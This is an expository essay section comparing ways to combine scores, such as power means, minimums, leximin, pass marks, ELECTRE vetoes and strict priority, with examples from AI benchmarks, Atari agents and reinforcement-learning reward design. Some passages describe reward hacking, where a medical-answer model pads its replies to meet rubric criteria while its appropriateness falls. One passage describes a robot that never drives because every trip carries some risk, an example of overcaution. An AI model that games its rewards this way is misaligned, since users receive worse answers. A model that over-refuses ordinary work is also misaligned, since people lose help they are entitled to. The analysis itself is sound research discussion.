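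The range of p matters just as much. Fourati stops at −1 because stricter rules depend almost entirely on the worst score. But GPT-5's score is close to 0 for most values of p below 0, so including the negative half of the range roughly halves the result. Averaging from p = 0 to p = 1 instead would give about 46%, even with the tiny floor.

The result also depends on how finely the designer divides the abilities, because a finer division makes any system more likely to score 0 somewhere. Each of the ten abilities consists of narrower skills. GPT-5 scored 0 on one of the skills within on-the-spot reasoning, adapting to unstated rules, so its score for that ability falls from 70 to 19 when Fourati uses a geometric mean within it, or to 5 if the skills have equal weights. Its score for auditory processing falls from 60 to almost 0.

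The zero in memory storage still matters, because GPT-5 had no appreciable ability to retain new information, such as the name of someone it met the day before. The reanalysis shows that GPT-5's total depends almost entirely on how much that gap counts, but there is little justification for choosing 24% over 36% or 46%.

### Harmonic means in AI benchmarks

Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) designed the benchmark *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* with a stricter rule. Its main score is the harmonic mean across 23 reasoning tasks, which range from arithmetic to sarcasm. They argue that people use language models for so many purposes that a good general reasoner should be capable in all areas, and that an ordinary average can hide failures on some tasks.

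The choice of mean changes the ranking of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. On a plain average over the tasks, R1 scores 35% and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best general-purpose model, scores 24%. On the benchmark's harmonic mean, R1 scores 6.8, behind both Gemini 2.0 Flash (9.8) and the smaller Flash-Lite (8.0). R1 did very well on counting objects and calculating with dates, but scored 0 on two tasks and 1.5 on a third.

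Zeros are a problem here too, so Kazemi and colleagues add 1 to every accuracy figure. R1's two zeros still make up about 60% of the sum of reciprocals that determines its score. Adding 5 instead of 1 would put R1 level with Gemini 2.0 Flash at about 18, and adding 10 would put it ahead, 27 to 25. Some of R1's lowest results are also worse than random guessing. The researchers attribute most such results to models whose output broke down before they solved the problem, leaving no answer to mark.

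Fourati cites BIG-Bench Extra Hard as support for his own measure, because GPT-4's revised AGI score of 7% is close to a result of about 6% on the benchmark. But the 6% is a harmonic mean, and it belongs to GPT-4o, a later model. GPT-4o's plain average over the 23 tasks is 23%, which is close to GPT-4's original AGI score of 27%. The scores are therefore close whether both are strict means or both are plain means, so the comparison can't show which kind of mean better measures general ability.

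*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well 26 models handle very long texts, and takes the harmonic mean of their scores in three categories: basic operations such as finding a fact, practical applications, and a set of broader tasks. A model with scores of 90, 90 and 30 would have an arithmetic mean of 70 and a harmonic mean of 54 (the paper's figure of 50.6 is a mistake). In practice, the harmonic mean hardly affects the ranking of the models, which has a correlation of at least 0.995 with the ranking by arithmetic mean.

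*PRISM-VLM* (2026), which ranks 42 small models that handle both images and text, also uses a harmonic mean, but there the choice of mean moves some models by up to 10 places. One likely reason Huang and colleagues see so little change is that each of their first two categories is already an arithmetic mean of several skills, so strong skills can offset a weak one in the same category before the penalty applies.

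### When abilities are complements

The case for a penalty depends on how people use the abilities. The arithmetic mean suits a user whose tasks are separate. But suppose every job has three steps, one each in mathematics, coding and writing, and fails if any step fails. If the scores are success rates and the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of finishing a job is the product of the three rates, which is 21.6% for B, 18.0% for C and 17.1% for A. The geometric mean is the cube root of that product, so it gives the same order.

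Michael Kremer built his "O-ring" theory of production (1993) on this idea, naming it after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the theory, output depends on the product of how well workers do each task, so one badly done task lowers the value of all the others. Economists call such tasks complements, because each is worth more when the others are done well. Tasks are substitutes if one can replace another.

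The harmonic mean suits a slightly different job, in which the user can see when a step has failed and repeats it until it succeeds. A step with a success rate of 0.4 takes 1/0.4 = 2.5 attempts on average, so the expected total is the sum of the reciprocals of the success rates. B needs 5.0 attempts, A 5.8 and C 5.9, the same order as under the harmonic mean.

Economic models of automation also use power means. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), for example, uses one to combine tasks into a final product. Economists usually describe these means by the elasticity of substitution, σ, where p = 1 − 1/σ. Tasks are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. The geometric mean is the neutral case, where σ = 1.

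The value of p also determines whether a weak ability can become a bottleneck. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses the economist Pascual Restrepo's definition, under which a task is a bottleneck if either output can't grow without limit unless the amount of that task does too, or the value of a little more of it grows without limit. The arithmetic mean has no bottlenecks, because other scores can always make up the difference. Under the geometric mean, an ability that stays weak while the others grow doesn't cap the overall score, but each extra point on it becomes more and more valuable. With three criteria, the harmonic mean is always less than three times the lowest score, so a weak ability does cap it.

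Some evidence from workplaces suggests that AI abilities are complements. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of interdependent steps. In their model, a firm may do best to give AI a step that people do better, if that step is part of a chain that AI carries out. They find that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones. An AI model that is competent at every step in a chain may therefore be worth more than one that excels at some and fails at others. This finding isn't enough to determine how large a penalty for imbalance an overall score should include.

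The main objection to these penalties is that many uses need only one ability. Someone who wants a contract translated loses nothing if the model is bad at geometry. Even when a job needs several abilities, a user can often hand the steps a model does badly to a person, a software tool or another model. Hendrycks and colleagues describe similar workarounds within AI systems, such as keeping a very long text in working memory to make up for missing long-term memory, or searching the web to make up for unreliable recall. They call these "capability contortions" and consider them brittle. They expect the use of working memory in place of long-term memory to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context, but it may be adequate for a task that takes an hour.

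Fourati offers a different justification, that human abilities depend on one another and that people who are good at one tend to be good at others. This is weaker support than it seems, because two abilities can go together across people when they share a cause, such as schooling, even if each is useful without the other. And if mathematics relies on another ability, a weakness in that ability should already have lowered the mathematics score. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics with 0 in long-term memory storage, so the mathematics problems evidently didn't require it.

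Most users probably have some jobs of each kind. Suppose some of a user's jobs need a single ability, divided equally among the three subjects, and the rest need all three in sequence. C succeeds 1.7 percentage points more often than B on the single-ability jobs and 3.6 points less often on the rest. C is therefore the better choice only if single-ability jobs make up more than about 68% of the total.

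## Minimum scores, pass marks and vetoes

Under the minimum, the strictest of the power means, B scores 60, A scores 40 and C scores 30. Raising A's mathematics mark from 95 to 100 would leave A's score at 40.

Scoring by the minimum is strict, but it rules out hidden failures. A model with a mean of 60 could have a 0 on one criterion, but a model with a minimum of 60 has at least 60 on all of them. However a user weights the criteria, the weighted average can't fall below the minimum, and it equals the minimum for a user who needs only the model's worst subject. The minimum is therefore a candidate's score under the weights that suit it least, whereas the "benefit of the doubt" method uses the weights that suit it best.

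The disadvantage is that excellence outside a model's weakest subject earns no credit. Suppose model E scores (59, 100, 100) and model B scores (60, 60, 60). B ranks higher, although E trails by only one point in mathematics and leads by 40 in both other subjects. E's mean is 86.3. In this sense the minimum can reward balanced mediocrity, because no lead in other subjects can make up for a lowest score that is one point lower. It doesn't reward evenness itself, since a model with (60, 100, 100) would tie with B and one with (61, 100, 100) would beat it.

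### Leximin

Leximin is a refinement of the minimum that breaks such ties. It works in three steps:

1. Sort each candidate's scores from lowest to highest.
2. Compare the lowest scores. If they differ, the candidate with the higher one wins.
3. If they are equal, compare the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on.

Economists mostly use leximin to share benefits fairly among people, with people in place of criteria. In *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (2024), for example, leximin means making the worst-off person as well off as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on.

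The sorted scores are (40, 45, 95) for A, (60, 60, 60) for B and (30, 75, 80) for C. Their lowest scores all differ, so leximin ranks them B, A, C, as the minimum does. Leximin ranks (60, 100, 100) above (60, 60, 60), which the minimum leaves tied, because its second-lowest score is 100 rather than 60. A candidate that dominates another always ranks above it under leximin, but the two can tie under the minimum.

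Leximin doesn't help E, however. B's lowest score is 60 and E's is 59, which decides the comparison at the first step, so E's two scores of 100 don't affect the result.

*Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) points out that no formula can turn profiles into single numbers that always reproduce the leximin order. A weighted sum can approximate it, with a weight of 1 on the lowest score, α on the second-lowest and α² on the third-lowest, where α is close to 0. Setting α = 1 gives a plain sum, and values between 0 and 1 give a compromise between leximin and the sum. B gets 60 + 60α + 60α² and E gets 59 + 100α + 100α², so E overtakes B, reversing the leximin order, once α is above about 0.024.

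### Noise in the lowest score

Random errors in test scores tend to lower the minimum but not the mean. Suppose a model's true level is 60 on each of ten criteria, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points. The mean of the ten scores is still 60 on average, because the errors tend to cancel out. But the lowest score is usually one with a negative error, and it averages about 55.4. The lowest score would average about 57.5 with three criteria and about 53.3 with 50.

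This bias hurts generalists most. Suppose a second model has a true level of 57 on one criterion and 80 on the other nine. Its 57 is so far below the rest that errors on the other criteria rarely affect the minimum, so its measured minimum averages about 57. It therefore tends to rank above the generalist, although its true minimum is 3 points lower.

Longer tests reduce the problem. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly has a standard error of about 4.9 points on a test of 100 questions, and reducing that to 3 takes about 270 questions per criterion. Another option that needs fewer questions is to retest each model, with new ones, on the criterion where it scored lowest. In the example, the generalist would score 60 on average on the second test.

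Even with perfect measurement, adding a criterion can lower a minimum score but never raise it, because the minimum changes only if the new score is lower than all the others. Minimums from test suites of different lengths are therefore not comparable, and a model can appear to get worse just because someone tested it on more criteria.

### Pass marks

A pass mark is a fixed level that a candidate must reach on a criterion, whatever its other scores. Designers can set a different mark for each criterion, or none at all for the less important ones. Candidates that pass everything still need ranking by some other rule, such as the mean. With the same mark in every subject, the result for A, B and C depends heavily on where the mark is:

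| Pass mark | Models that pass | Highest mean among them |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | A, B, C | C |
| 40 | A, B | A and B tie |
| 50 | B | B |
| 70 | None | – |

Raising a common pass mark until only one candidate is left picks the same winner as ranking by minimum score, but a designer can stop earlier and use the mean to choose among those who qualify. With a pass mark of 50, both B and E qualify, and E wins easily on the mean. With a pass mark of 60, E fails by one point. Such a sharp cutoff makes most sense where the criterion has a real threshold, such as the load a bridge must carry.

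When scores are noisy, several pass marks are much harder to meet than one. Suppose a model's true level is 63 on each of ten criteria, the pass mark for each is 60, and the errors again have a standard deviation of 3. The model has an 84% chance of passing each criterion but only an 18% chance of passing all ten, even though its true level is above every pass mark.

A rule that records only passes and fails also discards information. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge how well each response in a group met a list of criteria. The correct ranking was by the number of criteria each response truly met. Adding up the judge's confidence scores ranked the whole group correctly 75.3% of the time, compared with 31.4% for adding up its pass-or-fail verdicts. Some of this gap comes from ties, which are common with pass-or-fail verdicts.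 The researchers counted a tie as an error whenever one response was truly better.

### Pass marks in Chicago's schools

Pass marks can also change what people work on. The No Child Left Behind Act, a US law that took effect in schools in 2002, put great weight on the share of pupils who reached a "proficient" score. In effect, each school was a candidate, each pupil's score was a criterion, and the school's result was the number of criteria it passed.

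Suppose a school is judged by how many pupils reach a pass mark of 60, and three pupils are heading for scores of 30, 57 and 80. Ten more points for the weakest or the strongest pupil would leave the school's result unchanged, but three more for the middle pupil would add a pass. The school therefore has a reason to concentrate on pupils just below the mark. If it were judged by the mean score, a point would count equally for every pupil, and if it were judged by the lowest score, only the weakest pupil's score would matter.

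Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, looked for this effect in Chicago, where the school district had introduced a similar system of its own in 1996. They compared pupils who took a test after it began to count for the school with pupils who had similar scores in an earlier grade but took the same test before it counted.

After both reforms, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range. The least advantaged pupils did no better than before, and Neal and Schanzenbach report only mixed evidence of gains among the most advantaged in the 2007 version of the paper. The required standard varied between grades and years, and they concluded from the pattern of gains that the level of the pass mark affects which pupils get teachers' attention.

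The evidence that pass marks redirect effort is fairly strong, although the study measured test scores and not how teachers spent their time. It compared pupils from different years, so other changes in the schools could have affected the results. But a general improvement in teaching would probably have helped the weakest pupils too, and the same pattern appeared after two separate reforms.

### Vetoes in the ELECTRE methods

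A veto depends on how far a candidate trails a particular rival, not on a fixed level. Vetoes are central to the ELECTRE methods, which the French researcher Bernard Roy began to develop in the late 1960s after weighted scores proved hard to use in practice. Analysts have since used them to choose highway routes, airport sites and ways of managing nuclear waste.

Bouyssou, in *Outranking Methods*, describes the simplest version, ELECTRE I. It tests the claim that one candidate, x, is at least as good as another, y:

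1. Add up the weights of the criteria on which x scores at least as high as y.
2. Check that this sum reaches a required majority, such as 60% of the total weight.
3. Reject the claim if y leads x on any criterion by more than that criterion's veto threshold.

The weights work like votes, not exchange rates between points. A lead of one point wins a criterion's votes just as a lead of 50 does, and the size of a lead matters only if it triggers a veto.

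Suppose the three subjects have equal weights and the required majority is 60%, so two of the three are enough. A buyer who cares a lot about writing sets a veto threshold of 25 points for writing and none for the other two subjects.

| Claim | Subjects in favour | Lead against | Without the veto | With the veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is at least as good as A | Coding, writing | 35 in mathematics | Accepted | Accepted |
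| A is at least as good as C | Mathematics, writing | 30 in coding | Accepted | Accepted |
| C is at least as good as B | Mathematics, coding | 30 in writing | Accepted | Rejected |

The three opposite claims fail because each has only one subject in its favour. Without the veto, the results form a cycle in which B beats A, A beats C and C beats B. The veto breaks the cycle by blocking the claim that C is at least as good as B. The claim that B is at least as good as C still fails, so the two are incomparable.

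ELECTRE I then looks for a shortlist in which no candidate beats another and each candidate left out loses to at least one member. Here the shortlist is B and C. A is out because B beats it. C stays in although A beats it, whereas a shortlist taken from the top of an ordinary ranking would not include C and leave out A.

Vetoes can also protect specialists. If the buyer set a veto threshold of 30 points in mathematics, A's 35-point lead would block the claim that B is at least as good as A. With a veto, a large strength prevents a clear defeat and a large weakness prevents a clear win, whereas the minimum only takes the weakness into account.

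ELECTRE I also ranks E above B, because E is ahead in two subjects and trails by only one point in the third. *ELECTRE Methods* (Figueira, Greco and colleagues, 2010) describes later versions with an indifference threshold, the largest difference at which the analyst treats two scores as equal, which is useful when scores are noisy. However, ELECTRE methods can leave pairs of candidates incomparable and produce circular results, and users have to choose several thresholds that may be hard to justify.

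### Atari games and Agent57

AI researchers turned from the mean to something closer to a minimum when scoring the Atari benchmark, which tests whether one learning method can master 57 video games. They scaled each game's score so that 0% was random play and 100% was the human benchmark, and had usually reported the mean or the median.

The scale has no upper limit, so a few games can dominate the mean. MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, scored 27,469% on Beam Rider. Averaged over the 57 games, that score alone adds 482 percentage points to its mean. A program that matched the human benchmark on every game would have a mean of 100%. MuZero did no better than random play on another game, Venture.

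*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) describes a program built to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games. The program succeeded, but its mean score was lower than those of MuZero and the researchers' own improved version of an earlier program, R2D2, both of which failed to beat the benchmark on some games.

| Program | Mean | Median | Mean, each game capped at 100% | 5th percentile | Games above human |
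|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 5,662% | 2,382% | 89.9% | 0.03% | 51 |
| R2D2 (improved) | 5,462% | 2,358% | 96.9% | 93% | 54 |
| Agent57 | 4,766% | 1,933% | 100% | 117% | 57 |

The median ranks the programs in the same order as the mean, because it isn't affected by how badly a program does on its worst games. Capping each game's score at 100% of the human level before averaging reverses the order. The capped mean is a compromise between a mean and a set of pass marks, because a program gets partial credit below the human level and no extra credit above it.

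Agent57 learns strategies that range from mostly exploring to mostly using what it has already learned, and a controller chooses among them for each game. In Skiing, a program gets its reward only at the end of a run, so it must give distant rewards a lot of weight. When the researchers gave an earlier program the same high weight in every game, it beat the human benchmark on Skiing but became unstable across the full set. Agent57 could use the high weight just in the games where it helped.

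Agent57 needed far more training to pass the human benchmark on the last few games than on the rest. It passed 51 games within 5 billion frames of play, but needed 78 billion to pass Skiing, the last one.

Agent57's achievement is somewhat easier than it sounds. For each game, the researchers reported its best average score during training, which made it easier to pass the separate marks for all 57 games. They also acknowledged that the human benchmark may underestimate what people can do.

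*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced MEME, a program that beat the human benchmark on all 57 games with about 200 times less play than Agent57 needed. When two programs pass every game, the number of passes can't separate them, so they have to be compared on speed and on their scores in individual games. After 1 billion frames, MEME scored about 364,000 on Asteroids, compared with 105,000 for Agent57 after 90 billion. On Alien, Agent57 scored higher, with 253,000 to MEME's 84,000.

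### All-or-nothing rewards in training

Developers also have to combine criteria when they use scores to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model gets a reward for each answer it produces and becomes more likely to give answers like those with high rewards. For open-ended questions, a second AI model often checks each answer against a list of criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes a common reward, which is the sum of the weights of the criteria that the answer meets.

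With a weighted sum, a model can make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows this problem in a small open model, Qwen3-4B, trained on medical questions. After training, its score for coverage, which uses the same kind of detailed criteria as the training, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score for appropriateness, which uses separate criteria that physicians wrote about whether an answer gets the key decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

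The researchers then changed how the criteria were combined. In one version, they kept the wording of the criteria but sorted them into groups, and an answer earned credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it. When each criterion is scored 0 or 1, the credit for a group equals both the minimum and the product of its scores.

An all-or-nothing reward shifts the incentive towards the hardest criterion. Suppose a model meets two easy criteria 90% of the time each and a hard one 20% of the time, independently. Under a sum with equal weights, a one-percentage-point improvement is worth the same on any criterion. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it is worth 4.5 times as much on the hard criterion as on an easy one, because the two easy criteria are usually already met.

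| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups that must hold together, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with vetoes | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| All criteria in a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall judgement of the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

The vetoes in the table are conditions, such as delaying urgent care, that cancel the credit for a whole group. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss in appropriateness, while halving the maximum length of answers recovered almost none. But partial credit and a single overall judgement worked about as well as strict groups. The results are therefore good evidence against adding up separate scores for each criterion, but not for using the minimum in particular.

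None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the level of the untrained model. The researchers attribute this to the reward still adding up credit across groups, so that padding an answer still increases the reward. This can't be the whole explanation, because the version with a single group has no credit to add across groups and did no better.

Putting all the criteria in one group also gave the model less to learn from. The training method compares eight answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones, but about two thirds of these sets of answers got identical rewards, which left nothing to reinforce. A strict rule can therefore be a poor way to train a model that still fails most of the time, even when it is reasonable for judging a finished one.

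How much grouping helps also depends on the task. On ResearchQA, a test where the goal is broad coverage, the model trained with rewritten groups and vetoes scored slightly lower (61.1) than the model trained with a weighted sum (62.9).

Multiplying scores has shown a similar advantage in models that use software tools. *ToolRLA* (2026) multiplies the scores for different parts of a tool call, so a model that chooses the wrong tool gets no credit for filling in its settings well. Adding the scores instead raised the tool error rate from 15% to 22% and lowered the task completion rate by 8 percentage points.

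Other developers apply a veto only to the criteria they consider essential. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, set the whole reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Otherwise the reward is a weighted sum. Across 15 tests of visual reasoning, models trained this way scored on average 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than models trained only on whether the final answer was correct. The method also included several other changes, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the veto. In *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to act safely, breaking a strict rule gives a penalty score for that dimension but doesn't change the scores for the others.

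Some methods keep partial credit but give more weight to weak results. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) sets a minimum desirable level for each reward, so that a gain below it counts for more than a gain above it. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shifts weight during training towards criteria on which the model is behind or has stopped improving, and reports more balanced results and better performance than with fixed weights. When one criterion depends on another, *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) gives an answer less credit for the later step if it missed the earlier one.

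## Ranking by strict priority

A strict priority rule compares candidates on the most important criterion first and moves to the next criterion only if they tie. It is also called the lexicographic rule because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter, then the second, and so on.

A wins with 95 if mathematics comes first, C wins with 75 if coding does, and B wins with 60 if writing does. The rule favours the candidate who is best on the top criterion, who may be a specialist or a generalist. Specialists in other criteria get credit for their strengths only when there is a tie. Leximin also compares scores one at a time, but it starts with each candidate's lowest score instead of the same subject for everyone.

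The rule penalises all-rounders that don't lead in any subject. A model with scores of (94, 74, 59) would be one point behind the leader in every subject and have a mean of 75.7, against 61.7 for C. It would still lose to A, B or C, depending on which subject came first.

The Olympic medal table, for example, usually ranks countries by gold medals, then silvers, then bronzes, so a country with one gold ranks above a country with no golds and any number of silvers. In 2024 China and the United States both won 40 golds, and the United States came first because it had more silvers. Sorting by total medals can give a different winner, as it did at the 2008 Summer Games.

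### Why no single score can represent strict priority

A points system can reproduce the order of the medal table. If a gold is worth 1,000,000 points, a silver 1,000 and a bronze 1, the two rankings always match as long as no country wins 1,000 silvers or 1,000 bronzes.

This works because medals come in whole numbers. *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants* gives the exact conditions under which a weighted sum can represent a lexicographic rule when each criterion has a limited set of levels. In general, the smallest step on one criterion must be worth more than the largest possible combined gain on all lower-ranked criteria. If a test reports mathematics scores to one decimal place and coding scores run from 0 to 100, mathematics must have more than 1,000 times the weight of coding, or more than 10,000 times if mathematics scores have two decimal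 places.

If scores can take any value in a range, no weight is large enough. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954 that no other formula works either. The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose a formula did give every profile a number that matched the lexicographic order. Take two models with the same mathematics score, one with 0 in coding and one with 100. The second must get a higher number, so there is a gap between their numbers, and every such gap contains at least one fraction.
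2. Each possible mathematics score has its own gap. The gaps can't overlap, because any model with a higher mathematics score must get a higher number than any model with a lower one.
3. Each possible mathematics score therefore needs a fraction of its own. But there are more numbers between 0 and 100 than there are fractions, so the formula can't exist.

Under strict priority, no gain on a lower-priority criterion can make up for a loss on a higher-priority one. If mathematics comes before coding, a model that loses a thousandth of a point in mathematics can't make up for it with 100 extra points in coding.

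The problem disappears if the top criterion is a yes-or-no question. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) ranks permission above an AI agent's own preferences by compressing those preferences so that forbidden actions score below the best permitted one. A simple way is to squeeze the agent's values into the range from 0 to 1 and add 2 to the score of every permitted action.

Uncertainty brings the problem back, because each action then has only a probability of being safe. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes an option worse than every safe one. It proves that an agent with such preferences must compare options by two numbers, first the probability of avoiding that outcome and then, if the probabilities are equal, the expected value of everything else. Standard theory needs only one number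 because it assumes that a small enough risk of a terrible outcome is always worth taking for some gain.

That assumption is hard to give up in everyday life. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that shutdown instructions and moral rules should have strict priority over an AI system's other tasks. In its example, a robot may refuse to fetch a coffee by car because this would break the rule "don't kill". But every car journey has some chance of killing someone, so a robot that minimised this chance before considering anything else would never drive. The paper accepts that strict priority is much harder to apply when instructions are vague and outcomes are uncertain.

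### Ties, tolerances and cycles

Lower-priority criteria matter only when models tie on the higher ones, and precise measurement makes ties rare. Suppose two models' mathematics scores are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. If the test reports whole numbers, the models tie in about one comparison in 100, and only then does coding affect their ranking. With one decimal place, they tie in about one in 1,000. Real scores cluster more, which makes ties more common, but extra decimal places still make the lower criteria matter less.

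Many comparisons then depend on measurement error. If two models have true levels of 61 and 60 in mathematics and each measurement has a standard deviation of 3, the weaker model scores higher about 41% of the time, and the rule then ranks it first however bad it is at coding.

An obvious remedy is to treat small differences as ties. Suppose model F scores 70 in mathematics and 10 in coding, G scores 66 and 20, and H scores 62 and 30. Mathematics comes first, but a difference of 5 points or less counts as a tie.

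| Comparison | Difference in mathematics | Deciding subject | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| F and G | 4 | Coding | G |
| G and H | 4 | Coding | H |
| F and H | 8 | Mathematics | F |

G beats F, H beats G and F beats H, so there is no overall winner. In a knockout contest, any of the three could win, because the model that sits out the first round always wins the second.

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes the same problem through the example of an employer who considers intelligence far more important than experience. Because IQ tests are not perfectly reliable, the employer chooses the more experienced applicant when the scores are within 3 points. This rule seems reasonable, but it can produce a cycle among three applicants.

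Tversky also tested whether people make choices like this. He offered students pairs of gambles with chances of winning from 7/24 to 11/24 and prizes that fell from $5.00 to $4.00 as the chances rose. He showed the chances as sectors of a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. One student took the larger prize in 75–85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but took the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 gamble only 15% of the time. Six of the eight students in the main experiment had cycles in their majority choices.

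Tversky had picked those eight from a group of 18 because they seemed likely to behave this way, so the experiment can't show how common such cycles are. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsidered his data and more than 20 other studies, and argued that there was still no unambiguous evidence of cyclical preferences. Birnbaum (2010) found in four new studies that most people combine the attributes of a gamble, and that very few show the cycles that a related rule predicts. The tolerance rule is therefore probably a poor description of how most people choose, but an organisation that adopts it can still get cycles.

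There are two simple ways to avoid them. The first is to group scores into fixed bands. With bands of 60–69 and 70–79 in mathematics, F ranks first, H second and G third. The order is always consistent, but 69 and 70 count as different while 60 and 69 count as equal.

The second is to keep every candidate within the tolerance of the best score and choose among them on the next criterion. Here F and G are within 5 points of the best mathematics score, and G wins on coding. But the winner depends on whether F, a losing candidate, is included. If F drops out, the best mathematics score falls to 66, H comes within the tolerance, and H wins.

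### Strict priority compared with a gate

"Safety first" can mean either strict priority or a gate. With a gate, the candidates that reach a pass mark on safety compete only on capability. Suppose one model scores 92 for safety and 80 for capability, and another scores 95 and 50. With a gate at 90, both pass and the first wins on capability, whereas under strict priority the second wins because its safety score is higher.

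The two rules also give developers different incentives. With a gate, developers have no reason to improve safety beyond the mark, except to leave a margin for measurement error. They always have a reason to improve it under strict priority, where greater capability helps a model only if a rival ties with it on safety. The difference disappears if several models reach the maximum on the safety test, because they then compete on capability, as they would with a gate at the maximum.

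Shakerinava and colleagues compare strict priority and gates with a third rule, a penalty for risk. Suppose a robot can take a safe route in 10 minutes or a route that takes 6 minutes and has a 10% chance of an accident. If safety has strict priority, the robot takes the safe route. With a penalty, it takes the fast route if the penalty is less than 0.4 minutes per percentage point of risk. With a gate that allows an average risk of 5%, its best plan is to choose between the routes by tossing a coin, for an average travel time of 8 minutes.

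Shakerinava and colleagues note that a limit on average risk can make it optimal to choose at random whether to risk an accident. In their setting, a best plan without randomness always exists under strict priority. A gate that allows no risk also leads to the safe route, if one exists.

A gate requires someone to decide how much safety is enough. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) use a gate to train language models. They make a model as helpful as possible within a deliberately pessimistic limit on harm, then run a separate test to check with high confidence that it meets the real limit. This deals with measurement error, but someone still has to set the limit. Strict priority needs no such limit, which is useful when nobody knows how much safety is achievable.

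### Strict priority in AI training

Researchers have worked on lexicographic methods for reinforcement learning since at least 1998. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) introduced methods that work with many modern training algorithms. In one, the agent estimates how much of each reward every possible action will bring in the long run. It keeps the actions that are within a small tolerance of the best on the first reward, then narrows those down by the second, and so on.

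The proof that the agent learns the right behaviour requires a tolerance smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions, which developers generally can't know in advance. With a larger tolerance, small losses on the first reward can add up over time. If the agent values each step's reward at 99% of the previous step's, the total loss can reach 100 times the tolerance.

Skalse and colleagues compared their lexicographic agents with agents that maximise reward within a limit on safety costs. In a grid world with unsafe squares, where a random push moved the agent 10% of the time, one lexicographic agent was the safest but earned no reward. Two other lexicographic agents were about as safe as most of the reward-maximising agents and earned more reward than any of them.

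In a simulation of driving through a busy junction, all the agents crashed about as often as one that acted at random, but they still got better at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because an agent that can't improve on the first criterion moves on to the second. In a real car this behaviour would be a serious fault, and a pass/fail limit on crashes would have ruled out all of these agents.

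*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) raises more general objections to earlier lexicographic approaches. Many training methods rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the long-run value of a situation into an immediate reward and the value of the next situation. The equation doesn't apply to these approaches, so they lack theoretical guarantees. In practice, agents trained with them sometimes failed to reach their goal.

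Later work often uses the word "lexicographic" for something closer to a gate. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on recorded data, first to minimise safety costs and then to maximise reward while keeping those costs below a limit. The paper compares this method with several others on 12 simulated robot tasks. LexiSafe, LSPC-O and FISOR all stayed within the limit on every task.

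| Method | Average reward | Average cost (limit = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| LSPC-O | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| FISOR | 0.42 | 0.06 |

Yang and colleagues count any cost below 1 as safe, and LexiSafe does best by that standard. Ranking by strict priority would put FISOR first and LexiSafe last.

In a driving simulation with separate costs for crashes and speeding, a weighted sum failed to keep costs within the limits, even when crashes had 5,000 times the weight of speeding. LexiSafe succeeded. This doesn't prove that priority made the difference, because LexiSafe also adjusts its penalties during training, while the weighted sum had fixed weights.

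Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks safety goals above tasks to make an AI assistant corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. The assistant has five goals, in this order:

1. Defer to people.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

Nayebi proves that in a simple one-round game, this assistant's best strategy is always to wait for a person's approval and tell the truth.

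The proof uses a weighted sum in which some weights are much larger than others, which works because every goal's score has a limit. For example, the weight on avoiding irreversible effects must be more than 2B/c times the weight on the task, where B is the largest possible task score and c is the smallest penalty for an irreversible effect. If B is 1, the ratio must be above 20 when c is 0.1 and above 2,000 when c is 0.001. If penalties can be arbitrarily small, no finite weight is enough, as Debreu's argument implies.

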